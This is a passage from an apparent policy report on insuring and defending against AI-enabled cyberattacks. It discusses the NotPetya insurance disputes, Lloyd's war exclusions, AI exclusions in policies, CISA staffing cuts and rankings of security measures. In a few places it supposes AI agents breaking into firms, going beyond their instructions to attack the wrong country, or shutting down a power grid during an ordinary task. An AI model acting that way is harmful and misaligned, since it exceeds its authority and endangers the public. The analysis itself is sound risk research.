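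American insurers went further with electricity. They sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine the fire risk from electrical equipment at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year, with their backing, he opened a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Its staff tested samples, listed the products that passed and later inspected factories to check that new batches matched the samples. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval because insurers and local inspectors looked for it.

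Testing worked well for electrical goods partly because a lamp changes little in a year and the risk of fire doesn't adapt to exploit its weak points. An AI agent can change whenever its developer updates the model, and attackers look for weaknesses the testers missed, so a similar laboratory for agents would have to keep repeating its tests.

### Whether cyber insurers do this

*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a paper for the British research institute RUSI, concluded that cyber insurance did less to improve security than policymakers and businesses might hope. Insurers lacked good data on risk and struggled to put into practice the theory that insurance can improve security.

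*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on interviews with people who handle break-ins. It found that the lawyers who run a firm's response often limit what investigators write down and whom they tell, because a candid report could help someone suing the firm. Insurers then pay the claim without learning much about its cause.

Insurers can still change their customers' behaviour when their own losses rise. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication before selling cover. This probably improved security at some firms, but demand for better logins was growing anyway, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. A later section covers what insurers' claims records show about which security measures work best.

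It is also unclear whether the precautions insurers already ask for would help against AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, who claims that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she benefits if they think their present methods fail. The figure also depends on what counts as an incident, since login controls cannot stop a chatbot from giving a customer wrong information.

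### The NotPetya disputes

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia. The pharmaceutical company Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for updates automatically. According to the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and eventually over 40,000. It encrypted data and displayed a ransom demand.

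Merck claimed on its property insurance policies, which covered "all risks", including the corruption of data, but excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Merck reported the loss in July 2017, and most of its insurers refused the claim in August 2018. Their consultants, Kroll, had concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia, which Merck disputed.

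The insurers lost without any court deciding who was behind the attack. They argued that "hostile" covered any government action motivated by ill will. In May 2023 the appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a civilian company's accounting software, whether a government or a private criminal was responsible. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply. The trial judge also noted that insurers had known about cyberattacks for years and had not changed their wording.

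The appeal judges discussed an older case in which a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon. The war exclusion applied because the flare had obviously come from a military operation. In a shooting war, a court can recognise warlike damage without knowing whose aircraft caused it. Malicious software rarely comes with such clues. NotPetya, for example, looked like ordinary ransomware.

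Merck's remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the NotPetya attack. About $700 million was still in dispute, and the state's supreme court was about to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential.

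The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute. NotPetya damaged 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, and Mondelez claimed more than $100 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mondelez's insurer, Zurich, first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on 1 June 2018 under the war exclusion, and withdrew the denial in July (Masters, 2022). Mondelez sued in 2018, and the companies settled in 2022, again on confidential terms. Neither case therefore produced a ruling from a state's highest court.

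### Why one event can ruin an insurer

NotPetya was a correlated loss because a single software update damaged many companies at once. *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, argues that cyber insurance is more exposed to such losses than any other kind of insurance.

Suppose that an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total varies little from year to year:

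standard deviation = $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

An insurer with $130 million to pay claims would run short less than once in 500 years.

Suppose instead that the only danger is a flaw in software that all 10,000 firms use, with a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it at every firm. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. At $130 million a year, that is 77 years of premiums. For comparison, the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

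Real losses fall between these extremes, but even a weak link between firms matters. If *n* is the number of firms, *p* each firm's chance of a loss and *ρ* the correlation between any two firms' losses, then:

standard deviation = loss × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from $10 million to about $100 million. Adding customers would not help much, because the same event could hit them too.

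Past claims are also a poor guide to such losses. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening in 20 years. An insurer relying on records from 20 disaster-free years would underestimate the risk and charge too little. Lior lists three factors that help predict whether insurers will offer cover: profit, regulation, and the possibility of one event triggering many policies.

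### The Lloyd's rule on state-backed attacks

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022 it announced that, from 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023)). It reasoned that a state may attack in order to disrupt another country, so its attacks are more likely to cause failures in many places at once. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) acknowledges that some other attacks can do this too, and that not every state-backed attack does.

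*War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), a model clause from the Lloyd's Market Association, removes cover for attacks that form part of a war or the immediate preparation for one. It also removes cover for an attack by, or at the direction of, a state if the attack has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security, or on its functioning by disrupting essential services such as banks, hospitals or utilities.

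Suppose malicious software shuts down most British banks for a week and also wipes the computers of a furniture maker in Leeds and another in Norway, where little else is affected. If a foreign government ordered the attack, the Leeds firm has no cover, but the Norwegian firm does, because its computers are outside the country that suffered the major impact. If a criminal gang did it, both firms have cover. The Leeds firm's payment therefore depends on who carried out the attack, even though its damage is the same either way.

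The Merck ruling had made it irrelevant whether a state was behind an attack, but under the Lloyd's rule this matters again. The insurer and the customer must consider "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. An earlier model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), makes that government's view the "primary but not exclusive factor". But a government may stay silent to protect its intelligence sources or avoid a diplomatic crisis. *Attribution*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists six countries, including Australia, France and Germany, that say they have no legal duty to decide who was responsible or to publish the answer.

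Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, lists insurance among the legal consequences of attributing an attack to a state, and Clifford Chance expects attribution to cause more disputes than any other part of these exclusions. But the burden of proof stays with the insurer, so it should have to pay for an attack that nobody can trace. Cases where the evidence against a state is strong but incomplete are harder, because a firm with no working computers may not be able to afford a long dispute.

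AI could make these cases more common. For a week in July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder belonged to a company, a criminal or a government. A state and a gang using the same open-weight model might leave much the same traces. It is also unclear whether a state's agent is still "under the control of a state" if it goes beyond its instructions and attacks the wrong country. The Lloyd's Market Association declines to advise whether any of its listed clauses will work as an exclusion, because this depends on the facts and on local law.

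According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), some syndicates also thought the rule put them at a commercial disadvantage against insurers outside Lloyd's. Since 2025, syndicates that want to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war have had to do so explicitly, for example in a separate product. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* notes that many versions of the exclusion are now in use, so two firms that suffer the same attack could have quite different cover.

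### How insurers have treated AI

Before 2026, most policies did not mention AI, so they might cover AI failures that the insurer had never priced. Insurers call this "silent" cover. They had a similar problem with cyber risk, for example in Merck's property policies.

Many insurers are now excluding AI from their general policies. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office introduced standard wording that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover a business for harm to other people. The broadest version excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as libel when they arise from generative AI (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). A narrower version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only harms such as libel.

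These exclusions could apply broadly. Their definition of generative AI, given in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. If a builder relies on a plan that an architect drafted with a chatbot and a wall falls on someone, the insurer might argue that the injury arose from generative AI.

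Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use the new wording. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to using them. Fenwick, a law firm, says insurers add AI cover to some policies but more often exclude it. None of these sources gives the share of policies affected, and Kenneally's claim that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it is plausible but unmeasured.

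Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Reuters reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against AI systems that perform badly, give false information or infringe copyright. These policies mostly protect a business from the mistakes of the AI system it uses, so they are closer to a product guarantee than to protection against an AI-enabled attack.

Cyber policies have changed less. The law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that insurers have not widely adopted exclusions that would affect a victim in Hugging Face's position. Typical policies pay for unauthorised access, whether a person or a program gained it. But Reuters reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, and that companies are debating whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

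How a policy counts attacks can matter as much as who carried them out. Suppose a policy pays for damage above $100,000 per event, and a group of agents breaks into 30 of a firm's systems, doing $90,000 of damage to each. If this is one event, the policy pays $2.6 million. If it is 30 events, each falls below the threshold and the policy pays nothing. Stewarts warns that policies may not make clear whether thousands of agent actions with one underlying cause count as one event or many.

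The agent's operator has less reliable cover than the victim. The operator's cyber policy does not automatically pay for attacks on others, its professional liability policy usually requires a wrongful act by the company, and its general policy may now exclude AI. Many policies also exclude intentional harm, so the insurer might argue that the agent attacked deliberately, although Stewarts thinks intent should mean a human state of mind. As a result, insurers have little influence over the companies best placed to prevent such attacks.

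An AI exclusion also creates an attribution problem, because somebody has to show that AI was involved. Daniel Roth, who heads cyber claims for AXA XL in North America, told a conference that after a breach "we may never know for sure" (Fakti's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*, drawing on Reuters). Other speakers disagreed on whether AI belongs under cyber insurance, directors' liability or something new.

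Some insurers and lawyers want audits to decide who gets cover. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests asking whether a named person is accountable for each agent, which systems the agent can reach and what it must never do. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover will increasingly depend on permission limits, human approval, monitoring and records of each action. These are sensible checks, and similar controls might have limited the damage at Hugging Face. But both articles describe what insurers should or may do, and there is little evidence yet that firms that pass such checks suffer fewer losses.

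PYMNTS also warns that one fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims. The Lloyd's rule would not protect insurers from these claims, because the fault need not involve a state. The risk of so many claims from one fault also gives insurers a reason to exclude AI altogether, even where the average loss is small.

### A government backstop

If private insurers won't cover the largest losses, governments could take on part of them. The usual model is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers withdrew from the terrorism insurance market following the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible once total losses are large enough. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the US government promised to explore a backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks.

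The main argument for a backstop is that a government can borrow $10 billion and repay it over decades, while an insurer that owes $10 billion this year may collapse. Governments also tend to help after a disaster, as when the state took over firefighting from London's insurers after the Tooley Street fire. A government that agrees the terms beforehand can demand precautions and charge for the protection.

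*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government require AI developers to buy insurance from it against disasters too large for private insurers to cover. The government would charge each developer according to how risky experts judge it to be, which would give developers a reason to be careful even though they could never pay for such a disaster themselves. But the scheme relies on experts to estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

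The strongest objection is moral hazard. In the example of the 10,000 firms that share a flaw, if the government paid 80% of losses above $1 billion without charging for it, it would pay $7.2 billion in the $10 billion year, an average of $72 million a year. Insurers would pay the other $2.8 billion, and the fair premium would fall from $10,000 per firm to $2,800.

Now suppose that a $3,000 measure would halve every firm's damage. Without the backstop, it would cut the premium by $5,000, so firms would buy it. With the backstop, insurers would owe $1.8 billion in the bad year instead of $2.8 billion, and the premium would fall by only $1,000. Firms would not buy the measure, and taxpayers would pay for the extra damage. The government could avoid this by charging for its share of the losses according to risk or by making the measure compulsory, but, like insurers, it would have difficulty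 judging which firms are safe.

A backstop could also replace private cover that would have grown anyway. Munich Re expects the cyber insurance market to almost double, to about $28 billion, by 2030. A backstop would also need a rule for which disasters qualify. The terrorism law covers acts by people who aim to coerce the public or influence the government. An AI agent that shut down a power grid while pursuing an ordinary task would have no such aim, so a backstop copied from that law would leave out one of the cases that most needs it. It would be better to base the trigger on the size of the loss, regardless of who or what caused it.

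### Scores

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | 1 | Typical cyber policies pay whether a person or an agent broke in, but courts have not tested this and other policies increasingly exclude AI |
| Fast change | 1 | Insurers can change terms when policies renew, usually once a year, but they have often responded to AI by removing cover |
| Breadth | 2 | Insurance has worked for fires, cars and many other risks |
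| Attribution | 1 | The customer knows which insurer must pay, but the payment may depend on whether a state was behind the attack |
| Cost | 1 | Potential victims pay most of the premiums, and any effect on security is modest or unproven |

Insurance's score for attribution is an average of two quite different cases. It would be close to 2 for an ordinary break-in at one firm, where the attacker's identity seldom matters, but close to 0 for an attack that shuts down a country's banks or hospitals, because the insurer then has a strong financial reason to prove that a state did it.

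The score for breadth should also account for losses that happen together. Insurance works across many fields when losses are mostly independent, but a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses in all of them at once.

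## Defensive staffing: the US cybersecurity agency

Insurance can compensate a town after an attack on its water system, but somebody still has to remove the intruder and get the pumps running. Small utilities and local councils often can't afford people who can do this. In the United States, they can ask for help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA lost about a third of its staff between late 2024 and early 2026, then began hiring again.

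### What CISA's staff do

CISA helps defend the networks of civilian government departments. It also coordinates voluntary cooperation with operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, including water, electricity and finance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains.

CISA provides several kinds of help, according to Cybersecurity Dive's article on the agency's proposed 2027 budget. Field advisers show local governments and utilities how to strengthen their defences. Other staff carry out penetration tests, attacking an organisation's systems with its permission and reporting the weaknesses they find. CISA also runs CyberSentry, a programme that puts intrusion sensors on the networks of operators who join.

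Staff also pass on warnings. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and sent people to brief those at risk, including the state of Michigan (MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). Slotkin was arguing against cuts, so she had reason to choose a favorable example. But a small water company is unlikely to discover a threat like this by itself.

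CISA's penetration tests show how thinly this help is spread. The administration proposed cutting $19.3 million from the testing programme, which CISA expected to reduce the number of tests by about 60%, or perhaps 240. These figures imply that the full programme provides about 400 tests a year at around $80,000 each, an average of 25 for each of the 16 sectors.

### Headcount and budget

The staff figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

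| Date | Staff | Funded positions that fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2,102 | 2,675 |
| September 2022 | 2,671 | 3,345 |
| September 2024 | 3,395 | 3,732 |
| September 2025 | 3,178 | 3,732 |
| March 2026 | 2,285 | Not yet published |

News reports date most of the losses earlier than these figures do. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, citing Axios, reports that roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of 2025. Many of them took buyouts and probably stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working, which would explain the later dates in these figures. The government also changed its system for counting staff during 2025, which may account for some of the difference.

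The budget fell much less than the headcount, dropping 9% from $2.87 billion in fiscal 2025 to $2.61 billion in fiscal 2026. The administration had wanted to cut nearly $500 million and reduce the agency to 2,649 positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Congress made a little over half of the proposed budget cut.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $2.49 billion and 2,865 positions for CISA. That budget is $386 million below the 2025 level, a much smaller fall than the $707 million in the headline of AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*. The request would have cut 867 positions but still let CISA employ 580 more people than it did in March. In June a House committee approved a bill that would cut the agency by roughly 10% (Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill,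 cites cuts to cybersecurity* (2026)).

### The reasons for the cuts, and the replies

The motive for the cuts at CISA was partly political. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported that the White House resented what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative opinions. CISA had worked with technology companies to counter online misinformation during the 2020 election. The White House later accused the agency of being a hub of a "Censorship Industrial Complex", according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

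The administration also says it wants CISA to focus on defending federal networks and coordinating with infrastructure operators, without redundant advisers and programmes. The election complaint explains few of the job cuts, since the election security team has only 14 positions. Of the 867 positions, 301 were already vacant, and 223 belonged to a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed. If these groups do not overlap, they make up 60% of the total. Removing the inspectors is reasonable while they have no legal power to inspect. The vacancies are a weaker justification for the cuts, because layoffs and departures had created them.

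The cuts to field advisers and penetration tests are harder to justify, because both help the infrastructure operators whom the administration calls a priority. The administration proposed removing 71 advisers and adding 53 state coordinators, though 50 of the coordinators would be junior. CISA planned to end $45 million of training support and point people to free resources. It justified shrinking the CyberSentry programme by saying that better technology would let it spend less.

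Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told the Senate hearing that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security". He promised to look for gaps and ask for more money if he found them. The principle is sensible, but an agency that has lost many of its experienced people may find it harder to see its own gaps. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's ransomware warnings.

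In August, five Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to study the effects of the cuts. They wrote that little was known about the effects on CISA's programmes and services. One former senior official told Axios that with hundreds fewer people "we are undoubtedly doing less". The critics can show that CISA has fewer people and planned fewer tests, but they can't yet show that more attacks have succeeded as a result.

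The best evidence that the cuts went too far is that the administration began to reverse them. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency probably needed around 600 more people, close to the 580 vacancies that the 2027 request would have left. That month President Trump ordered agencies to prioritize defending federal systems (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, and was no longer bound by the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If nobody else leaves, these hires would raise CISA's staff from the March figure to about 2,900, still roughly 500 fewer than in September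 2024.

### More reports than people can check

While CISA was shrinking, the number of software flaws published each year kept growing. It reached about 48,000 in 2025, up from about 18,000 in 2020. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds a severity score and a list of affected products to published flaws. The database's staff fell badly behind in early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began to prioritise those that attackers already exploit and those in software the government relies on. Much of the growth in published flaws came before AI was good at finding them, so AI is only part of the cause.

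Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a related problem, because anyone can use a chatbot to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a very widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed the strain of checking so many worthless reports. Real flaws that AI finds also add to the work, because a maintainer has to understand each one and fix it without breaking something else.

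Gene Moody of Action1, a company that sells software for installing security updates, told ITPro that vulnerability analysis is "further behind the curve than it has ever been". He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his explanation is plausible. When analysts are overloaded, important flaws get mixed in with a mass of trivial ones, and defenders can no longer tell which to fix first. Federal agencies now have to fix some especially dangerous flaws within three days, which leaves little time for sorting.

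### A queue that hiring can't clear

Suppose a team can clear 100 reports a week. If 90 arrive each week, it keeps up. If AI tools then increase arrivals to 900, the backlog grows as follows:

growth in backlog = arrivals − reports cleared = 900 − 100 = 800 a week

Doubling the staff raises the number of reports cleared to 200 a week, but the backlog still grows by 700 a week. Tools that make the original team ten times as productive let it clear 1,000 reports a week, which is enough to keep up with new ones.

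But the team has spare capacity for only 100 backlogged reports a week. If the tools arrive after ten weeks, 8,000 reports are waiting and the team needs 80 weeks to clear them. If the agency also doubles the staff, the larger team can process 2,000 reports a week, including new ones, and clears the backlog in a little over seven weeks.

The agency would need staff even more if the tools could do only part of the job. Suppose they instantly do 80% of the work on each report and leave the rest, such as deciding whether a repair is safe to install, to a person. The original team then clears 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 reports a week, and the backlog grows by 400. Keeping up would take both the tools and a second team, which together could raise the total to 1,000.

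A team can also shorten the queue by ignoring most of the reports. If only 45 of the 900 describe serious flaws, handling 100 a week is more than enough, provided those 45 can be identified reliably and with little effort. NIST is trying to do this with its new priorities. But attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have put at the back of the queue.

The tenfold rise is illustrative. The number of published flaws rose less than threefold in five years, although the number reaching a particular team can change much faster.

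### What AI-assisted defenders have achieved

In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The organisers had prepared the contest software for automatic testing, whereas the control system of an old water plant would not be prepared in this way.

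Evidence from 2026 includes Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in, in which staff using AI agents did days of analysis in hours. The incident was real, but Hugging Face is full of AI experts, so other organisations may not get the same result. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates the search for flaws across critical infrastructure and gives private companies wider access to advanced models (EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*). The number of operators that have installed repairs would be a better measure of its success than the number of flaws it finds, because a utility with no engineer gains little from a longer list of its weaknesses.

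### What people add

Staff can change tasks quickly. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September he wanted staff who could "pivot from day to day". An adviser who worked with a power company last month can help a hospital this month, because both need backups, secure logins and a plan for running without computers. But a generalist may not know that restarting a particular pump too fast can burst a pipe.

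Defenders also don't need to know who the attacker is before they start work. CISA's CI Fortify programme helps operators keep essential services going and recover quickly, according to ExecutiveGov. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better protected against a foreign government, a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

CISA may move away from this kind of general preparation. In its October 2026 strategy, the agency promises to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage (The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026)). This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but the smallest operators, who have the fewest defenders of their own, may lose help. CISA has not said which services it will reduce.

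### Recruitment, pay and dependence on AI suppliers

Mullin said that recruiting the 600 people could take a year. If it does, and they arrive at a steady rate, 200 will be at work when a four-month adaptation buffer ends. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*, reports that in September about 250 recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances. The agency lost staff faster, as its official count fell by almost 900 in six months.

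Representative James Walkinshaw has warned that it will be hard to win back people whom officials publicly criticised and pushed out. CISA also proposed taking $18 million from its fund for extra cybersecurity pay and giving that pay only to people with unusual qualifications, although it competes with private firms for the same workers. The government can still recruit engineers from the private sector when it tries. Its Tech Force hired nearly 500 of them for various agencies in less than a year.

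A shortage of staff can also leave no one to carry out new duties. An executive order told CISA to train and assist state and local governments, but when EDUCAUSE published *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, the administration had given no detailed plan for how the agency would do this with its limited capacity.

AI tools ease the staff shortage but make defenders depend on the companies that supply them. A supplier can raise its prices, limit access to its best model or block security work by mistake, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators. An open-weight model avoids many of these problems, but it is usually some months behind the best closed models, and somebody has to run it. If most defenders use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of attack.

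### Scores with and without AI tools

| Test | Without AI tools | With AI tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | 1 | 1 | Hugging Face's defenders contained an agent attack with AI tools, but Services Australia's missed a simpler one |
| Fast change | 0 | 1 | Hiring takes longer than the adaptation buffer lasts; tools can keep pace, but only where staff can use and update them |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Employing defenders has worked against fires as well as cyberattacks |
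| Attribution | 2 | 2 | Staff can remove an intruder and restore services without knowing who it is |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | CISA costs under $8 a year per American, but taxpayers bear it rather than those who cause the harm; AI tools save labour and add suppliers' fees |

The score of 0 for fast change applies to an agency whose only response to more attacks is to hire. Experienced staff can learn a new kind of attack within days, and without them nobody would act on what the tools find.

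## Which security measures come first: an Australian rating and insurance claims

A hospital with money for one more security measure might spend it on better logins or on people to watch its network at night. Two published rankings differ on whether logins or monitoring should come first. Australia's cyber security agency graded 37 measures using its own specialists' judgement, while the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared firms' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims.

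### The Australian table

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on cyber security, grades the effectiveness of 37 security measures as essential, excellent, very good, good or limited. It also rates how much users will resist each measure and how much the measure costs to introduce and maintain. ASD bases the grades on its experience of responding to incidents and testing the defences of Australian government bodies. It calls the eight essential measures the Essential Eight and regards them as a baseline for every organisation. The table below shows seven of the 37 measures.

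| Measure | Effectiveness | User resistance | Upfront cost | Maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Essential | Medium | High | Medium |
| Updating applications promptly | Essential | Low | High | High |
| Regular offline backups | Essential | Low | High | High |
| Attack protections built into the operating system | Excellent | Low | Low | Low |
| Continuous detection and response | Excellent | Low | Very high | Very high |
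| Threat hunting | Very good | Low | Very high | Very high |
| Teaching users to avoid phishing | Good | Medium | High | Medium |

Threat hunting means searching a network for intruders who have not set off an alarm. Threat hunting and continuous detection are the only two of the 37 measures with very high costs, probably because both need skilled people all year round. Multi-factor authentication is rated higher and costs less, although users are more likely to resist it.

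ASD suggests a different order for each threat. Against spies who steal data, an organisation should start with the essential measures that stop malicious programs from running. Against ransomware it should start with backups, and against an employee who steals data, with controls on USB sticks and other removable storage. ASD dropped an earlier version's single numbered ranking because some readers misinterpreted it.

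Within each order, measures rated essential come before those rated excellent, whatever they cost. An organisation following the advice literally would buy expensive software to block unapproved programs before switching on the cheap protections in its operating system. A town council with little money could reasonably switch on those protections first.

The grades also depend on what ASD expects attackers to do. Securing internet-facing web applications is the measure that best fits the Medicare break-in, which involved no login. ASD grades it "very good", two steps below "essential".

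The table is old and still includes advice to block Flash, a browser add-on that Adobe stopped supporting at the end of 2020. ASD first published the Essential Eight in 2017, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. Most of the measures still apply, but ASD acknowledges that it designed the Essential Eight for computers on an organisation's own premises, before most organisations moved to cloud services.

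The table covers only what a single organisation can do for itself, so it leaves out liability and insurance. Legal duties appear only as a motive, since ASD lists mandatory breach reporting among the things that prompt organisations to improve. Staffing matters more than the grades suggest, because someone has to install the login system, and ASD names access to skilled professionals as something an organisation needs in order to improve its security at all.

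Even the top-graded measures are hard to put in place. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22% of federal bodies reached the second of three levels across all eight measures in 2025, down from 25% in 2023. ASD made that level harder to reach in November 2023, so the fall does not mean security got worse.

### Signal strength

Marsh McLennan tried to replace expert judgement with data. It asks organisations hundreds of questions about their security, most with yes or no answers, and it also keeps records of cyber claims in the United States. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matches the answers with events between November 2020 and November 2021. An event is either a paid claim or a notice to the insurer about an incident that caused no insured loss. For each measure, the study calculates:

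signal strength = chance of an event without the measure ÷ chance of an event with it

A signal strength of 2 means that firms without the measure had events twice as often as firms with it. A value below 1 means that firms with the measure had events more often.

The last column in the table below uses these figures to estimate how many events 1,000 firms would avoid in a year if all of them adopted the measure. Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had an event, or 96 in every 1,000. For fast patching, which 24% of firms reported, the event rate *y* among firms with the measure follows from:

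9.6% = (0.24 + 0.76 × 2.19) × *y*, so *y* ≈ 5.0%

If every firm had that rate, there would be about 50 events instead of 96.

| Measure | Signal strength | Firms reporting it | Events avoided per 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening (software that enforces secure settings on every machine) | 5.58 | 96% | 15 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 53 |
| Basic security operations centre | 2.19 | 88% | 12 |
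| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 46 |
| Multi-factor authentication for all three uses below | 1.44 | Not published | |
| – for remote logins | 1.25 | Not published | |
| – for administrators | 0.85 | Not published | |
| – for the most sensitive data | 0.84 | Not published | |

Hardening has the highest signal strength, but almost every firm already has it, so further spending on it would help few firms. Fast patching would prevent about three times as many events, and managing administrator rights would prevent even more. The estimates assume that each measure causes the whole difference between firms with it and firms without it, which is unlikely. They also can't be added together, because firms tend to adopt several measures at once.

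### How reliable the ratios are

Marsh McLennan's study gives neither the number of firms nor a margin of error. Suppose that there were 1,000. Then 40 would lack hardening, and the published figures imply about 18 events among them and 78 among the other 960:

(18 ÷ 40) ÷ (78 ÷ 960) = 45% ÷ 8.1% ≈ 5.5

One more or one fewer event among the 40 would change the ratio by 0.3. Chance could plausibly add or remove six events, which would put the ratio anywhere between 3.7 and 7.4. Hardening would still rank first throughout that range, but 5.58 is a rough estimate.

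A smaller sample would be a more serious problem. With 250 firms, only ten would lack hardening. Five events among those ten and 20 among the other 240 would give a ratio of 6.0. One more or one fewer event among the ten would change the ratio to 7.2 or 4.8, and three fewer would reduce it to 2.4, below the figure for administrator rights.

Even a very large sample would not show that hardening prevents break-ins, because the study considers each measure separately. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 firms are badly run and have a 40% chance of an event, while the other 900 have a 6% chance. Hardening makes no difference to either group, but the 40 firms that lack it are all badly run. Those 40 have 16 events. The other 60 badly run firms have 24 and the well-run firms have 54, which makes 78 among the firms with hardening. The signal strength is then:

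(16 ÷ 40) ÷ (78 ÷ 960) ≈ 4.9

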